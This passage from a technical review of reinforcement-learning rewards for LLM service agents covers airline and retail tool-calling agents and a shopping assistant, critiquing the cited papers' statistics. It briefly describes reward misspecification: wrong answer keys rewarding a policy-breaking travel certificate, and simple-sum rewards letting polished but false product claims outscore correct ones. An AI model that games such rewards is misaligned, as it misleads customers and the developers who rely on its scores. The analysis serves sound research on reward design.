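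The airline conversations were also much longer. Wei and colleagues compare several actions taken from the same state at each turn, so each turn needs its own set of attempts. With four attempts per turn, a ten-turn conversation would require 262,144 rollouts. Modecrua and colleagues instead ran four rollouts per task and compared turns at the same position. If the agent looks up a booking at turn 5 in one rollout but has already reached the cancellation in another, the lookup's reward of 0.3 is compared with the cancellation's 1.0, even though both actions may be right.

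As a result, the comparison gave lookups an average per-turn advantage of only about +0.05. In a failed rollout the outcome advantage was about −0.87, so the total was about −0.82 and the update made the lookup less probable. The agent has to find the right booking before it can cancel it, so the training discouraged a necessary step. Partial matches were affected too, with their average advantage falling from +0.11 to −0.11 once the team added the outcome. Modecrua and colleagues call this advantage misalignment.

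The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't explain why the agent got worse. Successful rollouts also contain lookups, where the positive outcome advantage encourages them. Outcome advantages within a group sum to zero, and the team found lookups about equally common in successful and failed rollouts, so the two effects should roughly cancel. The paper's average of −0.65 for lookups is hard to reconcile with that count. A sparse outcome reward also gives every lookup in a failed rollout a negative advantage, without the +0.05 to offset part of it, yet the large model gained 10 points with that reward.

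### Recalibrating the rewards

The team's remedy is a procedure called Iterative Reward Calibration, which sets each reward according to how well that kind of turn predicts success. It has five steps:

1. Collect a large set of rollouts from the current agent. The team used 5,952.
2. Compare each turn with the answer key and assign it to a class, such as exact match, lookup or error.
3. For each class, calculate the correlation between a rollout containing such a turn and the rollout succeeding.
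4. Make the reward for the class proportional to that correlation, or set it to 0 if the correlation is below a threshold.
5. Work out the advantages that the new rewards would produce, and check that each class has the sign the designer intended. If any sign is wrong, start again.

The procedure stops when all the signs are right and the average reward in a rollout correlates well enough with success. This took two or three rounds. The next table gives the counts behind the main changes.

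| Class of turn | Frequency in successful rollouts | Frequency in failed rollouts | Old reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 68.4% | 1.3% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Partial match | 54.2% | 45.8% | 0.5 to 0.99 | unchanged |
| Lookup | 50.1% | 50.0% | 0.3 | 0 |
| Other state change | 1.0% | 2.6% | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Error | 12.0% | 88.0% | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The reward for lookups became 0 because lookups did not predict whether the agent would succeed. State changes outside the answer key were rare but more common in failures, so their small reward became a small penalty.

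Data from other agents support both changes. Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SABER*, analysed τ-bench conversations by GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and a Qwen3 model. They compared the number of state-changing calls and the number of lookups in each conversation with those in a successful reference conversation. On the airline tasks, each extra or missing state change cut the odds of success by 87% to 96%, depending on the model, while each extra or missing lookup cut them by only 4% to 19%. Part of this difference comes from the scoring, since an agent that makes the wrong number of changes will usually leave the database in the wrong state. The counts also don't show whether the agent looked up the right thing.

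Lookups can be useful even if their correlation is near zero. Nearly every competent agent looks up the customer and the booking, whether or not it later makes a mistake, so lookups don't distinguish good rollouts from bad ones. If an agent often forgot to check the booking, the correlation would be different and the same procedure would reward lookups. The right reward therefore depends on what the agent currently gets wrong. In these rollouts, errors had the largest gap of any class, which gives some support to *SpeechGym*'s penalty for failed calls, but not to its flat reward for successful ones.

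The team didn't apply its own rule throughout. Errors had the strongest link with failure, yet their penalty stayed at −0.1, a tenth the size of the reward for an exact match. The team seems to have chosen the published values more by judgement, informed by the counts, than by formula.

Modecrua and colleagues also fixed the comparison with the answer key, which had treated the text "123" and the number 123 as different. They report that the fix removed 23.5% of false positives, although this kind of error would mark correct calls as wrong, which is normally called a false negative.

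### The hybrid advantage

The second part of the remedy changes how advantages are computed from rewards. It borrows a method from Ding, Le and colleagues (2025). In *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization*, they trained a model to solve mathematics problems by writing and running code over at most three turns. They calculated a discounted return-to-go for each turn and standardized these returns over all turns in all rollouts. Combined with partial credit for wrong answers whose code resembled that of correct ones, this raised the average score on five mathematics tests from 49.8% with GRPO to 51.3%.

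Modecrua and colleagues add a second term:

$$A^{\text{hybrid}}_{i,k} = \frac{g_{i,k} - \bar{g}}{s_g} + \lambda A^O_i$$

Here $g_{i,k}$ is the return-to-go from turn $k$, with the outcome (0 or 1) counted as the last turn's reward, and $\bar{g}$ and $s_g$ are the mean and standard deviation of these returns across the group's rollouts. The team set the discount $\gamma$ to 0.9, so a distant outcome adds little to an early turn's return. To compensate, the second term adds the ordinary outcome advantage, scaled by $\lambda = 0.3$, which gives every turn in a successful rollout some credit, however early it came.

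An invented example shows the effect on lookups. Four rollouts of a cancellation task each last five turns and start with the same lookup. In two of them, the agent makes the right cancellation at turn 3, but one of these two agents then issues a travel certificate that the customer isn't due, and fails. In the other two, the agent changes nothing and fails. With the recalibrated rewards, the opening lookup has these values:

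| Rollout | Return from the lookup | After standardizing | Hybrid advantage | Advantage with a sparse reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right cancellation, succeeds | 1.47 | 1.51 | 2.03 | 1.73 |
| Right cancellation, then fails | 0.74 | 0.31 | 0.13 | −0.58 |
| No change, fails | 0 | −0.91 | −1.08 | −0.58 |
| No change, fails | 0 | −0.91 | −1.08 | −0.58 |

The lookup receives no reward of its own, but it gets credit for the cancellation two turns later, and in the second rollout that credit outweighs the failure. In the last two rollouts, the same lookup gets a more negative advantage than before. The hybrid therefore offsets the effect of failure for a lookup that leads to a correct action, but not for lookups in general.

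When the team recalculated the advantages for its 5,952 rollouts, the average advantage had the wrong sign for two classes under MT-GRPO and for none under the hybrid. But the correlation between a turn's advantage and the outcome of its conversation fell from 0.836 to 0.489. The update now depends more on matching the answer key and less on whether the agent completed the task.

### Results by version

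The table brings together the main versions of both agents. A training step is one update of the model's weights.

| Training | Small model: success | Small model: steps | Large model: success | Large model: pass^4 | Large model: steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8% | 0 | 58.0% | not reported | 0 |
| Sparse reward, plain GRPO | not run | | 54.0% | 30% | 480 |
| Sparse reward, MT-GRPO | 64.6% | 60 | 68.0% | 44% | 60 |
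| First per-turn scale | 57.3% | 116 | 54.0% | 28% | 187 |
| First per-turn scale with hybrid advantage | not run | | 56.5% | 32% | 251 |
| Recalibrated rewards | 66.7% | 180 | 69.5% | 53% | not reported |

The recalibrated rewards produced the best result for each model, but most of the large model's improvement came from sparse rewards alone. Sparse rewards raised its success rate by 10 points over the untrained model, and recalibration added another 1.5. The small model gained 0.8 points from sparse rewards and another 2.1 from recalibration. The caption to the paper's main table mistakenly describes the total gains, 2.9 points for the small model and 11.5 for the large one, as gains over the sparse version rather than over the untrained models. The large model's extra 1.5 points amount to three more successes in 200 test conversations. That difference could easily be chance, because the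 test has only 50 tasks and the simulated customer, by Barres and colleagues' count, makes a task-ending mistake in 13% of airline conversations.

With the first reward scale, the hybrid formula alone raised the large model's success rate only from 54% to 56.5%, still below the untrained model's. Wrong-signed advantages probably didn't cause most of the damage, since correcting them recovered so little.

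The rise in pass^4, from 44% to 53%, would matter more to an airline, but a score of 53% isn't possible on the test the team describes. The test has 50 tasks with four attempts at each, and each task counts as either a full success or a failure, so the score must be a multiple of 2%. The small model's scores of 64.6% and 66.7% are also impossible with 200 attempts. Perhaps some conversations crashed, or the team ran more trials on some versions, but the team doesn't explain the discrepancy.

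The small model's 66.7% is also the top of the range, 59.1% to 66.7%, that the paper's list of versions gives for that run. The team seems to have tested it several times and reported the highest score. If so, some of the 2.1-point advantage comes from choosing the best result on the test tasks. A second run with recalibrated rewards and a higher learning rate (the size of each update) reached 62%, below the untrained model. A third, which also had the repaired comparison and a new prompt, reached 68% after 430 steps, but the paper still reports 66.7% as the result.

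### What else differed between the runs

Modecrua and colleagues attribute 70% of the 14-point gap to the learning rate, which was three times higher in the sparse run. They attribute another 25% to how the two rewards distributed the update over turns, and only 5% to advantages with the wrong sign. They have no run that changes only one of these factors, so the percentages are estimates at best.

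If the split is roughly right, the misaligned advantages lowered success by 0.7 points and the lower learning rate lowered it by 9.8. At the higher learning rate, the per-turn version with the first reward scale would then have reached about 64%, worse than with a sparse reward but well above the untrained model.

A low learning rate doesn't explain why the agent fell below its starting point, though, because smaller updates should leave it closer to where it began. The length of training may partly explain the drop. The sparse run that reached 68% stopped after 60 steps, while the per-turn run continued for 187. The small model also declined markedly on the sparse reward after step 70. The large model's other sparse run lasted 480 steps and ended at 54%, the same as the per-turn run.

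These two sparse runs weaken the comparison considerably. The paper labels one GRPO and the other MT-GRPO, but without per-turn rewards every $A^I$ is zero and the MT-GRPO formula reduces to ordinary GRPO. If both runs used only the outcome, they had the same reward and advantages, yet they finished 14 points apart. Differences in training settings can therefore produce a gap as large as the one between sparse and per-turn rewards.

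The better run may not have been sparse at all. To explain its success, the team reports that 86.4% of its update went to turns where the agent could match the answer key, and none to lookups. A sparse outcome reward can't divide the update this way, because it gives every turn in a rollout the same advantage, as the paper's diagram shows. The run may also have used a reward for calls that matched the key. Its rewards would then have been very close to the recalibrated scale, which would explain why recalibration added so little.

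The small model's runs aren't a clean comparison either. The reported run with recalibrated rewards had a quarter of the sparse run's learning rate, three times as many steps and four times the penalty for drifting from the reference model. The best evidence for recalibration may be the 430-step run, which reached 68% with the same learning rate and drift penalty as the sparse run that had started to decline by step 70. This suggests the recalibrated rewards kept training stable for longer, but the new prompt could have contributed, and no sparse run used it. The retail experiment in the next section tests how to spread credit over turns with better controls.

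### Old tasks and wrong answer keys

The agents had probably practised on earlier versions of most of the test tasks. They were trained on the original airline tasks and tested on the revised ones in τ²-bench. Barres and colleagues explain that they checked the old tasks by running simulations, rewrote unclear instructions and split the scoring into separate checks. Both benchmarks have 50 airline tasks. Modecrua and colleagues describe the training and test tasks as non-overlapping, and take the results as evidence that the agent can handle tasks it has not seen. The likely overlap applies to every trained agent, so it doesn't favour one reward over another, but it makes the 11.5-point gain less impressive.

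The team also tested the trained small model on other parts of the benchmark, where it solved 77.4% of retail tasks and 32% of telecom tasks. Without scores for the untrained model on the same tasks, we can't tell whether the airline training helped.

Many of the training tasks also had faults. According to Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a page on a public leaderboard for agents, 24 of the 50 tasks have known problems, such as wrong answer keys, contradictory policies or ambiguous descriptions. Cuadron and colleagues give an example in which the policy allows compensation for a delayed flight only after the agent has changed or cancelled the booking. The customer wants neither, so the agent should issue nothing, but the answer key requires a $150 certificate. Sierra corrected further wrong answers in the airline, retail and telecom tasks when it released τ³-bench in March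 2026.

A wrong key also distorts a sparse reward, because the correct final database comes from the same key, but per-turn rewards add to the distortion. On the delayed-flight task, an agent that breaks the policy earns 1.0 for the certificate turn plus the reward for success, while an agent that follows the policy earns neither. The calibration procedure can't detect the error because it measures each class of turn against success as the key defines it. A wrong certificate therefore counts as an exact match in a successful rollout, which supports keeping the reward at 1.0.

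## A retail service agent: one reward spread over all turns or concentrated on a few

The airline agent's two sparse-reward runs finished 14 points apart, so its other runs are weak evidence on how to spread a reward over a conversation. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner comparison in *Coverage, Not Targeting*. They trained copies of a retail agent on the same practice conversations and changed only the reward. The best copy got partial credit for unfinished jobs, spread evenly over every turn. Giving that credit only to turns that made visible progress worked no better than giving it to random turns.

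### One batch of conversations and one update

The agent is Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters. Zhou and colleagues took its tasks from the retail part of τ²-bench, keeping only those that depend only on the final database. For each repetition of the experiment, called a seed, the untrained model held 48 conversations, six on each of eight tasks. The team then gave several copies of the model one GRPO update each, using the same 48 conversations but different rewards.

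They stopped after one update because copies that differ hold different conversations, and a later gap between them could come from those conversations rather than from the reward.

| Version | Score for the whole rollout | Credit for each turn |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 0 or 1 | The full advantage |
| Graded, even | Share of the required database changes made correctly | The full advantage |
| Graded, progress turns | Same as above | A portion of the advantage, according to the progress made in that turn |
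| Graded, random turns | Same as above | The same portions, moved to random turns |
| Three-level, even | 0, 0.5 or 1 | The full advantage |

If $A_i$ is the advantage of rollout $i$ and $\Delta S_t$ is the rise in its score at turn $t$, the even version sets $a_t = A_i$ for every turn. The version for progress turns sets

$$a_t = A_i \cdot \frac{\max(\Delta S_t, 0)}{\sum_u \max(\Delta S_u, 0)}$$

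so that the portions add up to $A_i$.

Zhou and colleagues call the graded versions "dense", meaning that they give partial credit at the end of the conversation, which the first section called a graded outcome reward. Many other papers use "dense" for a reward at every turn. How much information a reward carries and which turns get credit are separate choices. A graded score can distinguish a half-finished exchange from an untouched order, but it doesn't show which turn went wrong.

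Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *CM2*, make the same distinction for agents scored by a model judge. Their judge answers a detailed checklist of yes-or-no questions about each turn, but they found training more stable when they assigned the resulting reward coarsely instead of step by step. Their agent scored 8 points higher on τ²-bench than the same model after supervised fine-tuning alone. The airline team, by contrast, changed both at once, since its first per-turn scale added information from the answer key and gave some turns far more credit than others.

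### The scores

The main measure is the percentage of the database fields changed by the correct solution that have the right value at the end. The team tested each copy four times on each of 19 tasks outside the training batch.

| Training | Mean score | Difference from untrained | Difference from graded, even |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.522 | | −0.041 |
| Sparse | 0.484 | −0.038 | −0.079 |
| Graded, even | 0.563 | +0.041 | |
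| Graded, progress turns | 0.510 | −0.012 | −0.053 |
| Graded, random turns | 0.513 | −0.016 | −0.052 |
| Three-level, even | 0.560 | +0.038 | −0.003 |

The version with random turns has four seeds, and its differences use only those four. The others have five.

Spreading graded credit evenly over all turns beat the sparse reward in four of five seeds. A one-sided test that pairs the scores by task and seed gives p = 0.003, and a more cautious analysis that also resamples the seeds puts the gain between 0.009 and 0.149. Spreading the credit evenly also beat concentrating it on progress turns in all five seeds, though by about 0.01 or less in two of them.

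The paper also concludes that a sparse reward makes the agent worse than no training at all, but the evidence for this is weaker. The copies trained with sparse reward scored below the untrained model in four of five seeds. A paired t-test on the five published differences gives t = −2.20, which falls short of the ±2.78 needed for significance at the 5% level. Spreading credit evenly improved on the untrained model, but that difference is also below the threshold (t = 1.36).

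The measure also favours the graded versions, because they were trained on nearly the same quantity, while the sparse version was trained on complete success. The share of tasks solved completely is therefore the fairer comparison. It was 40.3% for even credit, 36.7% for the untrained model, about 35% for the sparse reward and 34.0% for credit on progress turns. Each figure comes from 400 conversations, so the model trained with even credit solved about 14 more tasks than the untrained model.

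Such differences are small compared with the noise in the test. When the team retested four of its trained copies, their scores changed by +0.061, −0.042, +0.112 and +0.159. The simulated customer probably contributed to this variation. Barres and colleagues counted task-ending mistakes by the customer in 12% of retail conversations, and Zhou and colleagues used the untrained Qwen3-14B as their customer. They reduced the problem by testing competing versions in the same session, which removes any shift that affects all versions equally but not the random variation in individual conversations.

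The three-level score kept 96% of the graded reward's advantage over the sparse reward, so the exact amount of partial credit hardly mattered. Rollouts differed in score in 65% of groups under the sparse reward and 90% under the graded rewards. A single intermediate score is apparently enough to get a signal from most groups in which every rollout fails.

### The control with random turns

On the four seeds they share, putting credit on random turns scored 0.014 higher than putting it on progress turns, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to +0.10. If credit on progress turns did badly because it picked the wrong turns, random turns should have done worse still. The interval is too wide to rule out an effect from the choice of turns, but the result gives no evidence that choosing them by progress helped.

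Zhou and colleagues recommend this control for any method meant to identify the turns that mattered. Such a method changes both how many turns get credit and which ones. Moving the same portions of credit to random turns keeps the number fixed, so any remaining difference comes from the choice of turns.

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) shows how misleading results can be without a control of this kind. Training agents to predict their next observation, alongside the main task, raised their success rate. But agents trained on shuffled or random text instead of the correct predictions did at least as well, averaging 78.8% against 68.6% in one matched comparison, so the extra training helped for some reason other than the information in it.

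The placement did matter in other experiments. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent for simulated household tasks. Its credit at each step combines a score for the whole rollout with a comparison of individual steps, and the comparison gets more weight at steps where the model's own response was more surprising. The trained agent succeeded in 96.88% of tasks. Shuffling the weights among the steps of each rollout lowered the success rate to 88.54%, below the 93.05% achieved with the best constant weight. Every step kept some credit in all three versions, so this experiment doesn't test concentrating the reward on a few steps. The 96.88% comes from a single training run.

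Ge (2026), in *Coverage, Not Credit*, comes closer to the retail experiment, and Zhou and colleagues cite it as a parallel finding. Ge improved an agent by testing small random changes to four groups of parameters, one for each stage of its work, such as choosing a tool or writing the final answer. Giving more trials to the stages that caused failures never measurably beat an even split on the training tasks. Concentrating on a random stage lowered average success during training by 0.074, but concentrating on the stage with the most blame lowered it by only 0.003. On tool functions that the agent hadn't practised with, a milder form of targeting beat the even split by 0.047, over six seeds.

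### Why lookups go without credit

Zhou and colleagues attribute the result to coverage. A task succeeds only if the agent gets a chain of calls right, and concentrated credit trains too few of those calls.

Suppose a customer wants to exchange a pet bed and an office chair from a delivered order. In Yao and colleagues' retail environment, the exchange tool needs the order number, the numbers of the old and new items, and a payment method. The agent has to make about six calls:

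1. Find the customer's account from an email address.
2. Read the customer's profile, which lists the payment methods.
3. Read the order, which lists the old items.
4. Look up the available pet beds.
5. Look up the available office chairs.
6. Exchange both items.

The store's policy allows only one exchange call per order, so the agent must collect all the items first. The database doesn't change until call 6, the exchange. If the rollout has an advantage of 1.2, spreading credit evenly gives 1.2 to each call and to the messages in between, while crediting only progress turns gives 1.2 to the exchange and 0 to the five lookups. Random placement gives 1.2 to one randomly chosen turn, so it also leaves most of the chain without credit.

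Real rollouts looked much like this. In 98% of them, all the measured progress occurred in one turn. In every successful rollout, the details in the final call came from earlier lookups. In a smaller set of saved conversations, 72 of the 76 identifiers in the final calls appeared nowhere in the customer's brief, so the agent had to look them up.

To compare tasks, the paper defines verifier information density as

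$$V = \frac{k}{C}$$

where $C$ is the number of calls that success depends on and $k$ is the effective number of turns on which the check registers progress. If $w_t$ is turn $t$'s share of the progress, the standard formula for such an effective number is $k = 1/\sum_t w_t^2$. It gives 1 when a single turn has all the progress, 2 when two turns share it equally, and about 1.5 when they split it 80 to 20. For retail tasks, $k$ is 1 and $C$ is 5 to 8, so $V$ lies between 0.12 and 0.20. The paper uses 0.15 as a typical value.

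A check of the database alone can't do much better. Reading an order doesn't change the database, so the check can't distinguish a useful lookup from a pointless one. Without a judge or an answer key for lookups, $V$ can't exceed the share of necessary calls that change the database.

Spreading the reward evenly over all turns also gives correct lookups in a failed rollout a negative advantage, which Modecrua and colleagues blamed for part of their agent's decline. But the version that spread the reward evenly performed best in the retail experiment, which is further reason to doubt their explanation.

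Pernot and Retault (2026), in *Drowning in Routine*, give a theoretical reason to expect the opposite result. They call a turn routine if every action the model could take there leads to the same distribution of outcomes. When credit is spread evenly over all turns, the credit on routine turns averages out to zero but adds noise to every update. Under their assumptions, the signal-to-noise ratio with perfect per-turn credit, divided by the ratio with evenly spread credit, grows as $\rho^{-1/2}$, where $\rho$ is the share of turns that aren't routine. The relative advantage of per-turn credit therefore doubles when that share falls to a quarter of its previous value.

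$C$ includes every call that success requires, even one that the agent always gets right, such as finding the account by email. Under Pernot and Retault's definition, however, that call can be routine, and crediting it teaches the agent nothing. Coverage matters for necessary calls that the agent sometimes gets wrong. The untrained Qwen3-14B completed the chain of calls in about 70% of rollouts, so it had room to improve, but the paper doesn't report how often each kind of lookup went wrong.

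### The simulated crossover

Concentrated credit ought to work if the check registers enough of the chain. Zhou and colleagues used a simulation to look for the point where concentrated credit outperforms credit spread evenly over all turns. A small neural network chooses one of ten actions in each of 12 turns. Some turns are necessary and have one correct action each. A necessary turn counts only if all earlier necessary turns were also right. The team varied the share of necessary turns that the check could score separately and kept the total credit per rollout equal.

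| $V$ | Concentrated credit minus even credit |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.43 |
| 0.25 | −0.36 |
| 0.5 | −0.27 |
| 0.75 | −0.11 |
| 1 | +0.36 |

Even credit scored 0.53 however many turns the check covered, while concentrated credit rose from 0.10 to 0.89 as coverage increased. The two scored the same at a coverage of about 0.81, and this crossing point ranged from 0.75 to 0.91 for chains of four to ten turns.

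It would not be safe to carry that threshold over to language models.

The simulated network starts with no knowledge, so it stays at chance on any turn that receives no credit, whereas Qwen3-14B could already look up an order before this training. The team also tried to reproduce the crossover with the smaller Qwen3-8B by supplying the reward function with the correct lookups, but concentrated credit still never overtook even credit. They read this as further support for even credit, though it also means the crossover near 0.8 has appeared only in the simulation.

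### Two replications

The second benchmark is *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025), a widely used test of tool calling. The multi-turn part of its third version uses fixed user messages, which removes the noise of a simulated customer. A program checks the software's state after every user turn and registers about two of the five or six necessary steps, so $V$ is about 0.4.

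With Qwen3-8B and eight seeds, crediting only the steps that the check registers lowered the success rate by 0.036 compared with even credit (p = 0.027). Crediting random turns lowered it by 0.034, and the rate fell in all eight seeds. The difference between the two was 0.002, with a 95% interval inside ±0.031. The evidence that the choice of turns mattered little is therefore much firmer here than in the retail experiment.

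The team then repeated the test with ToolACE-2-8B, a tool-use model from the Llama 3.1 family. Concentrated credit lowered success by 0.048 over 32 seeds, with a 95% interval from 0.033 to 0.063. The drop was 0.034 in the first eight seeds, too uncertain to rule out zero, but a planned set of 20 more seeds showed a drop of 0.054 with an interval that excluded zero.

The versions in these comparisons also differ in total credit. The even-credit version gives every turn the full advantage, so a ten-turn rollout receives ten times as much credit in total as it does when the turns split one advantage. A cap on the size of each update should largely cancel out this difference. To check, the team trained further copies of ToolACE-2-8B on 20 seeds, with the same total credit for every version.

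| Turns that receive credit | Compared with even credit of the same total | Compared with ordinary even credit |
|---|---|---|
| One turn | −0.048 | −0.081 |
| Steps the check registers (about 3) | −0.017 | −0.050 |
| Random turns (about 3) | −0.003 | −0.036 |
| All tool calls (5 to 6) | +0.010 | −0.023 |
| All turns | | −0.033 |

Spreading the credit over about three turns instead of one raised success by 0.031, and spreading it over all tool calls added another 0.027. Both gains are statistically significant and fit the coverage account. But dividing evenly spread credit by the number of turns lowered success by 0.033 on its own, so about two thirds of the 0.050 deficit in the second row comes from the amount of credit rather than its concentration. Crediting three random turns also worked about as well as crediting all turns with the same total, which we wouldn't expect from the coverage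 account.

The clear loss is in the first row, where a single turn gets all the credit, as in retail. The amount of credit is a less likely explanation in retail, because the copies trained with even and concentrated credit moved about equally far from the untrained model.

### Agents too weak to benefit

The choice of reward made no detectable difference with Qwen3-4B, which completed the chain of calls in only 24% of retail rollouts. Llama-3.1-8B, which solved 2% of the tasks before training, also showed no effect. Llama-3.3-70B failed all 32 of its attempts, so size alone wasn't the problem. The telecom tasks also showed no difference, because their partial scores had too few intermediate values to distinguish the versions of the reward.

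Zhou and colleagues count these results as successful predictions, since an agent that rarely completes the chain gives any version of the reward little to reinforce. But almost any theory of credit would predict the same. For developers, the lesson is that partial credit for database changes does little to help an agent that seldom makes one. The voice agent in *SpeechGym* had a similar problem, but it was rewarded for each successful tool call, so rollouts that never reached the right change could still earn different rewards.

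### Longer training

One update from 48 conversations shows which way a reward first pushes the model, but the result can change over a full training run. In *ProCredit*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained agents to completion three times with each method on AppWorld, where an agent carries out requests across simulated apps. The table gives the share of test tasks completed.

| Model | Untrained | Sparse | Graded, even | Graded, plus credit by turn |
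|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 17.8% | 66.3% | 65.4% | 71.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 19.5% | 72.8% | 74.8% | 78.2% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 37.3% | 75.0% | 76.4% | 78.7% |

Here the sparse reward helped greatly, and *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) also reports that outcome rewards alone can be enough for small models on long interactive tasks. Partial credit didn't reliably improve on the sparse reward, but crediting progress by turn did. These results seem to reverse both retail findings.

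The way Ma and colleagues assign the credit removes much of the conflict. They rerun the task's checks after every turn and let $\Phi_t$ be the share that pass. With $R$ as the final outcome and $T$ as the last turn, the return from turn $t$ is

$$G_t = R + 0.5\,(\Phi_T - \Phi_{t-1})$$

They subtract the average return for the task and add the result to the ordinary advantage of the whole rollout. A lookup just before a correct change therefore gets the same credit as the change itself, because the same progress still lies ahead of it. Turns after the change get less. Every turn keeps its share of the rollout's advantage, so this method does not concentrate the reward in the sense used in the retail experiment.

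In the furniture exchange, all the progress comes in the last call, so their formula gives every call up to that point the same credit. The formula can improve on even credit only when progress arrives in several stages. Zhou and colleagues tested a similar return-to-go on BFCL with five seeds. It scored 0.045 higher than crediting the steps that the check registers, and about the same as even credit.

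The formula has no discount. When Ma and colleagues added one by setting $\gamma$ to 0.95, completion fell to 68.5%, 68.2% and 65.1% for the three models, and the two larger models did worse than they had with the sparse reward. Discounting gives early turns less credit in longer conversations, so the agents learned to finish sooner and skipped steps that harder tasks required.

None of the retail versions added information about individual lookups. A model judge that reads the transcript can detect whether the agent opened the right order, even though the database hasn't changed. Zhou and colleagues accept that such a judge may supply information the final-state check misses. Wei and colleagues supplied similar information by rewarding their agent for useful searches. A judge that credits only a few turns could still leave necessary calls untrained, so a developer would need the random-turn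 control to find out whether the judge's choice of turns was helping.

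## A shopping assistant: quality rewarded only after correctness

A program can grade the furniture exchange in the last section because only one final database is correct. Shopping advice has no single correct answer. If a shopper writes that the family is going camping for the first time and wants the trip to feel cozy, string lights, a folding chair and many other products could all be reasonable suggestions. A good answer must still suggest products that fit the request, make only true claims about them, and help the shopper decide.

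*ChatShopBuddy* (Cheng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) trained an assistant on such questions with a reward that counts the quality of the advice only if the answer is correct. The team, from Renmin University and the retailer JD.com, started from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, an open model that reasons at length before it answers. The assistant can search the web and a commercial product catalog.

### Three checks and a quality score

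The team wrote a benchmark, SmartShopBench, with 1,680 queries that range from vague searches to product comparisons and requests for buying advice. The team used 1,560 queries for training and kept 120 for testing. Each query is a single question, and the assistant may make several tool calls before it gives its final answer.

A grader that combines fixed rules with a language model first applies three pass-or-fail checks:

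- **Product correctness:** the answer displays product cards (panels with an item's name and price) when it should and in the right format, the products meet the shopper's core needs, and the text explains each product it mentions.
- **Description faithfulness:** the claims about each product match its real attributes.
- **Text relevance:** the text addresses the question.

Another grader gives the answer a quality score $q$ between 0 and 1, based on seven criteria. Some concern structure, such as whether the answer identifies the factors that should decide the choice and suggests a next step. Others concern depth, such as whether it compares the chosen product with alternatives and points out risks. The grading is strict, so an answer gets credit for safety only if it states safety as a principle of selection rather than mentioning it in passing.

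### The gated reward

An answer that fails any of the three checks scores 0. For an answer that passes all three, the reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 + 0.5\,q^5 & \text{if } q < 0.7 \\ 1 + 0.5\,q^5 + 0.05\,u & \text{if } q \ge 0.7 \end{cases}$$

where $u$ is a model judge's score for tool use, which depends on whether the calls had the right parameters and their results contributed to the answer. A condition that an answer must meet before a further reward counts is called a gate. This reward has two, one for correctness and one for quality.

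For comparison, suppose a developer added the share of checks passed to the quality score. The table shows both rewards for four invented answers to the camping question, assuming full marks for tool use. The first answer is well argued but wrongly describes a chair as waterproof.

| Answer | Checks passed | $q$ | Gated reward | Simple sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polished but false | 2 of 3 | 0.9 | 0 | 1.57 |
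| Correct but plain | 3 of 3 | 0.4 | 1.005 | 1.40 |
| Correct and good | 3 of 3 | 0.7 | 1.134 | 1.70 |
| Correct and excellent | 3 of 3 | 0.9 | 1.345 | 1.90 |

Under the simple sum, the false answer scores higher than the plain correct one because it gains more points for polish than it loses for failing the check. The gated reward prevents this by counting polish only when an answer passes the check.

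The fifth power makes quality matter mainly near the top of the scale. Raising $q$ from 0.4 to 0.5 adds only 0.01 to the reward, while raising it from 0.9 to 1 adds 0.20. Cheng and colleagues chose this shape to push the model beyond answers that barely pass. However, the training standardizes rewards within each group, as GRPO does, so a single answer at 0.5 among correct answers at 0.4 gets as large an advantage as a single correct answer among incorrect ones.

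The gated reward can therefore still teach the model when every answer in a group is correct, which a sparse reward can't. It doesn't help when every answer in a group fails, which is where *SpeechGym*'s per-turn rewards helped most. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a book of lessons from training language models on a small budget, warns that a gate can't shape behavior if almost every rollout fails, and suggests supervised fine-tuning first. Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned first, on 480 example rollouts written by a larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2-reasoner. This raised the share of answers passing all three checks from 12.7% to 60.4% before reinforcement learning began.

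### Why lowering the weight on polish may not be enough

A developer could keep the simple sum and give quality a smaller weight. In the table, the false answer scores lower than the plain one once the weight on $q$ drops below two thirds. But in a group where every answer fails the same check, even a tiny weight on quality would teach the model to write better-argued false answers.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, found a similar problem in mathematics. They gave a model one point for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens, which is much easier than answering correctly. Halving the weight on length hardly changed how often the model exceeded the limit on AIME, a set of hard competition problems. When they instead gave the length point only for correct answers, accuracy on AIME rose from 50.2% to 53.3%, but on four other tests it stayed the same or fell by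 about a point. This condition worked better with the team's own variant of GRPO, which standardizes each reward separately before adding them. With that variant, accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%. Cheng and colleagues standardize the total, so their setup is closer to the one with the mixed results.

In Verma's more dramatic case, an agent that answered questions by searching Wikipedia earned a weighted sum of rewards for a correct answer and for basing it on the retrieved text, minus penalties for wasteful or malformed searches. By step 1,000 the training score had risen to about 0.50, but the share of exactly correct answers on held-out questions had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%. Some of Verma's early tests used only about 36 questions per dataset, so the size of the fall is uncertain. Verma then multiplied everything except the correctness reward by a factor that is 0 for a wrong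 answer and rises smoothly with correctness. In a later comparison, an agent trained without this factor did worse.

Verma prefers a smooth gate to a hard one partly because it keeps the reward differentiable. GRPO doesn't need a differentiable reward, since it differentiates only the probabilities of the model's tokens. The better argument for a smooth gate is that nearly correct answers still get some reward. Any gate on penalties also means that a wrong answer is no longer penalized more when the model ran a dozen pointless searches.

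When quality is rewarded only if the answer is correct, it can carry a large weight without making up for errors. *StructReward* (2026), a method for training models to reason about images, gives 0.25 for a correct final answer and, only if that answer is correct, up to about 0.86 more for correct steps. In *ChatShopBuddy*, correctness is worth twice the maximum quality reward.

### Training on shorter reasoning

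Cheng and colleagues also wanted the assistant to answer quickly, but their reward doesn't mention length. They influenced it through their choice of rollouts:

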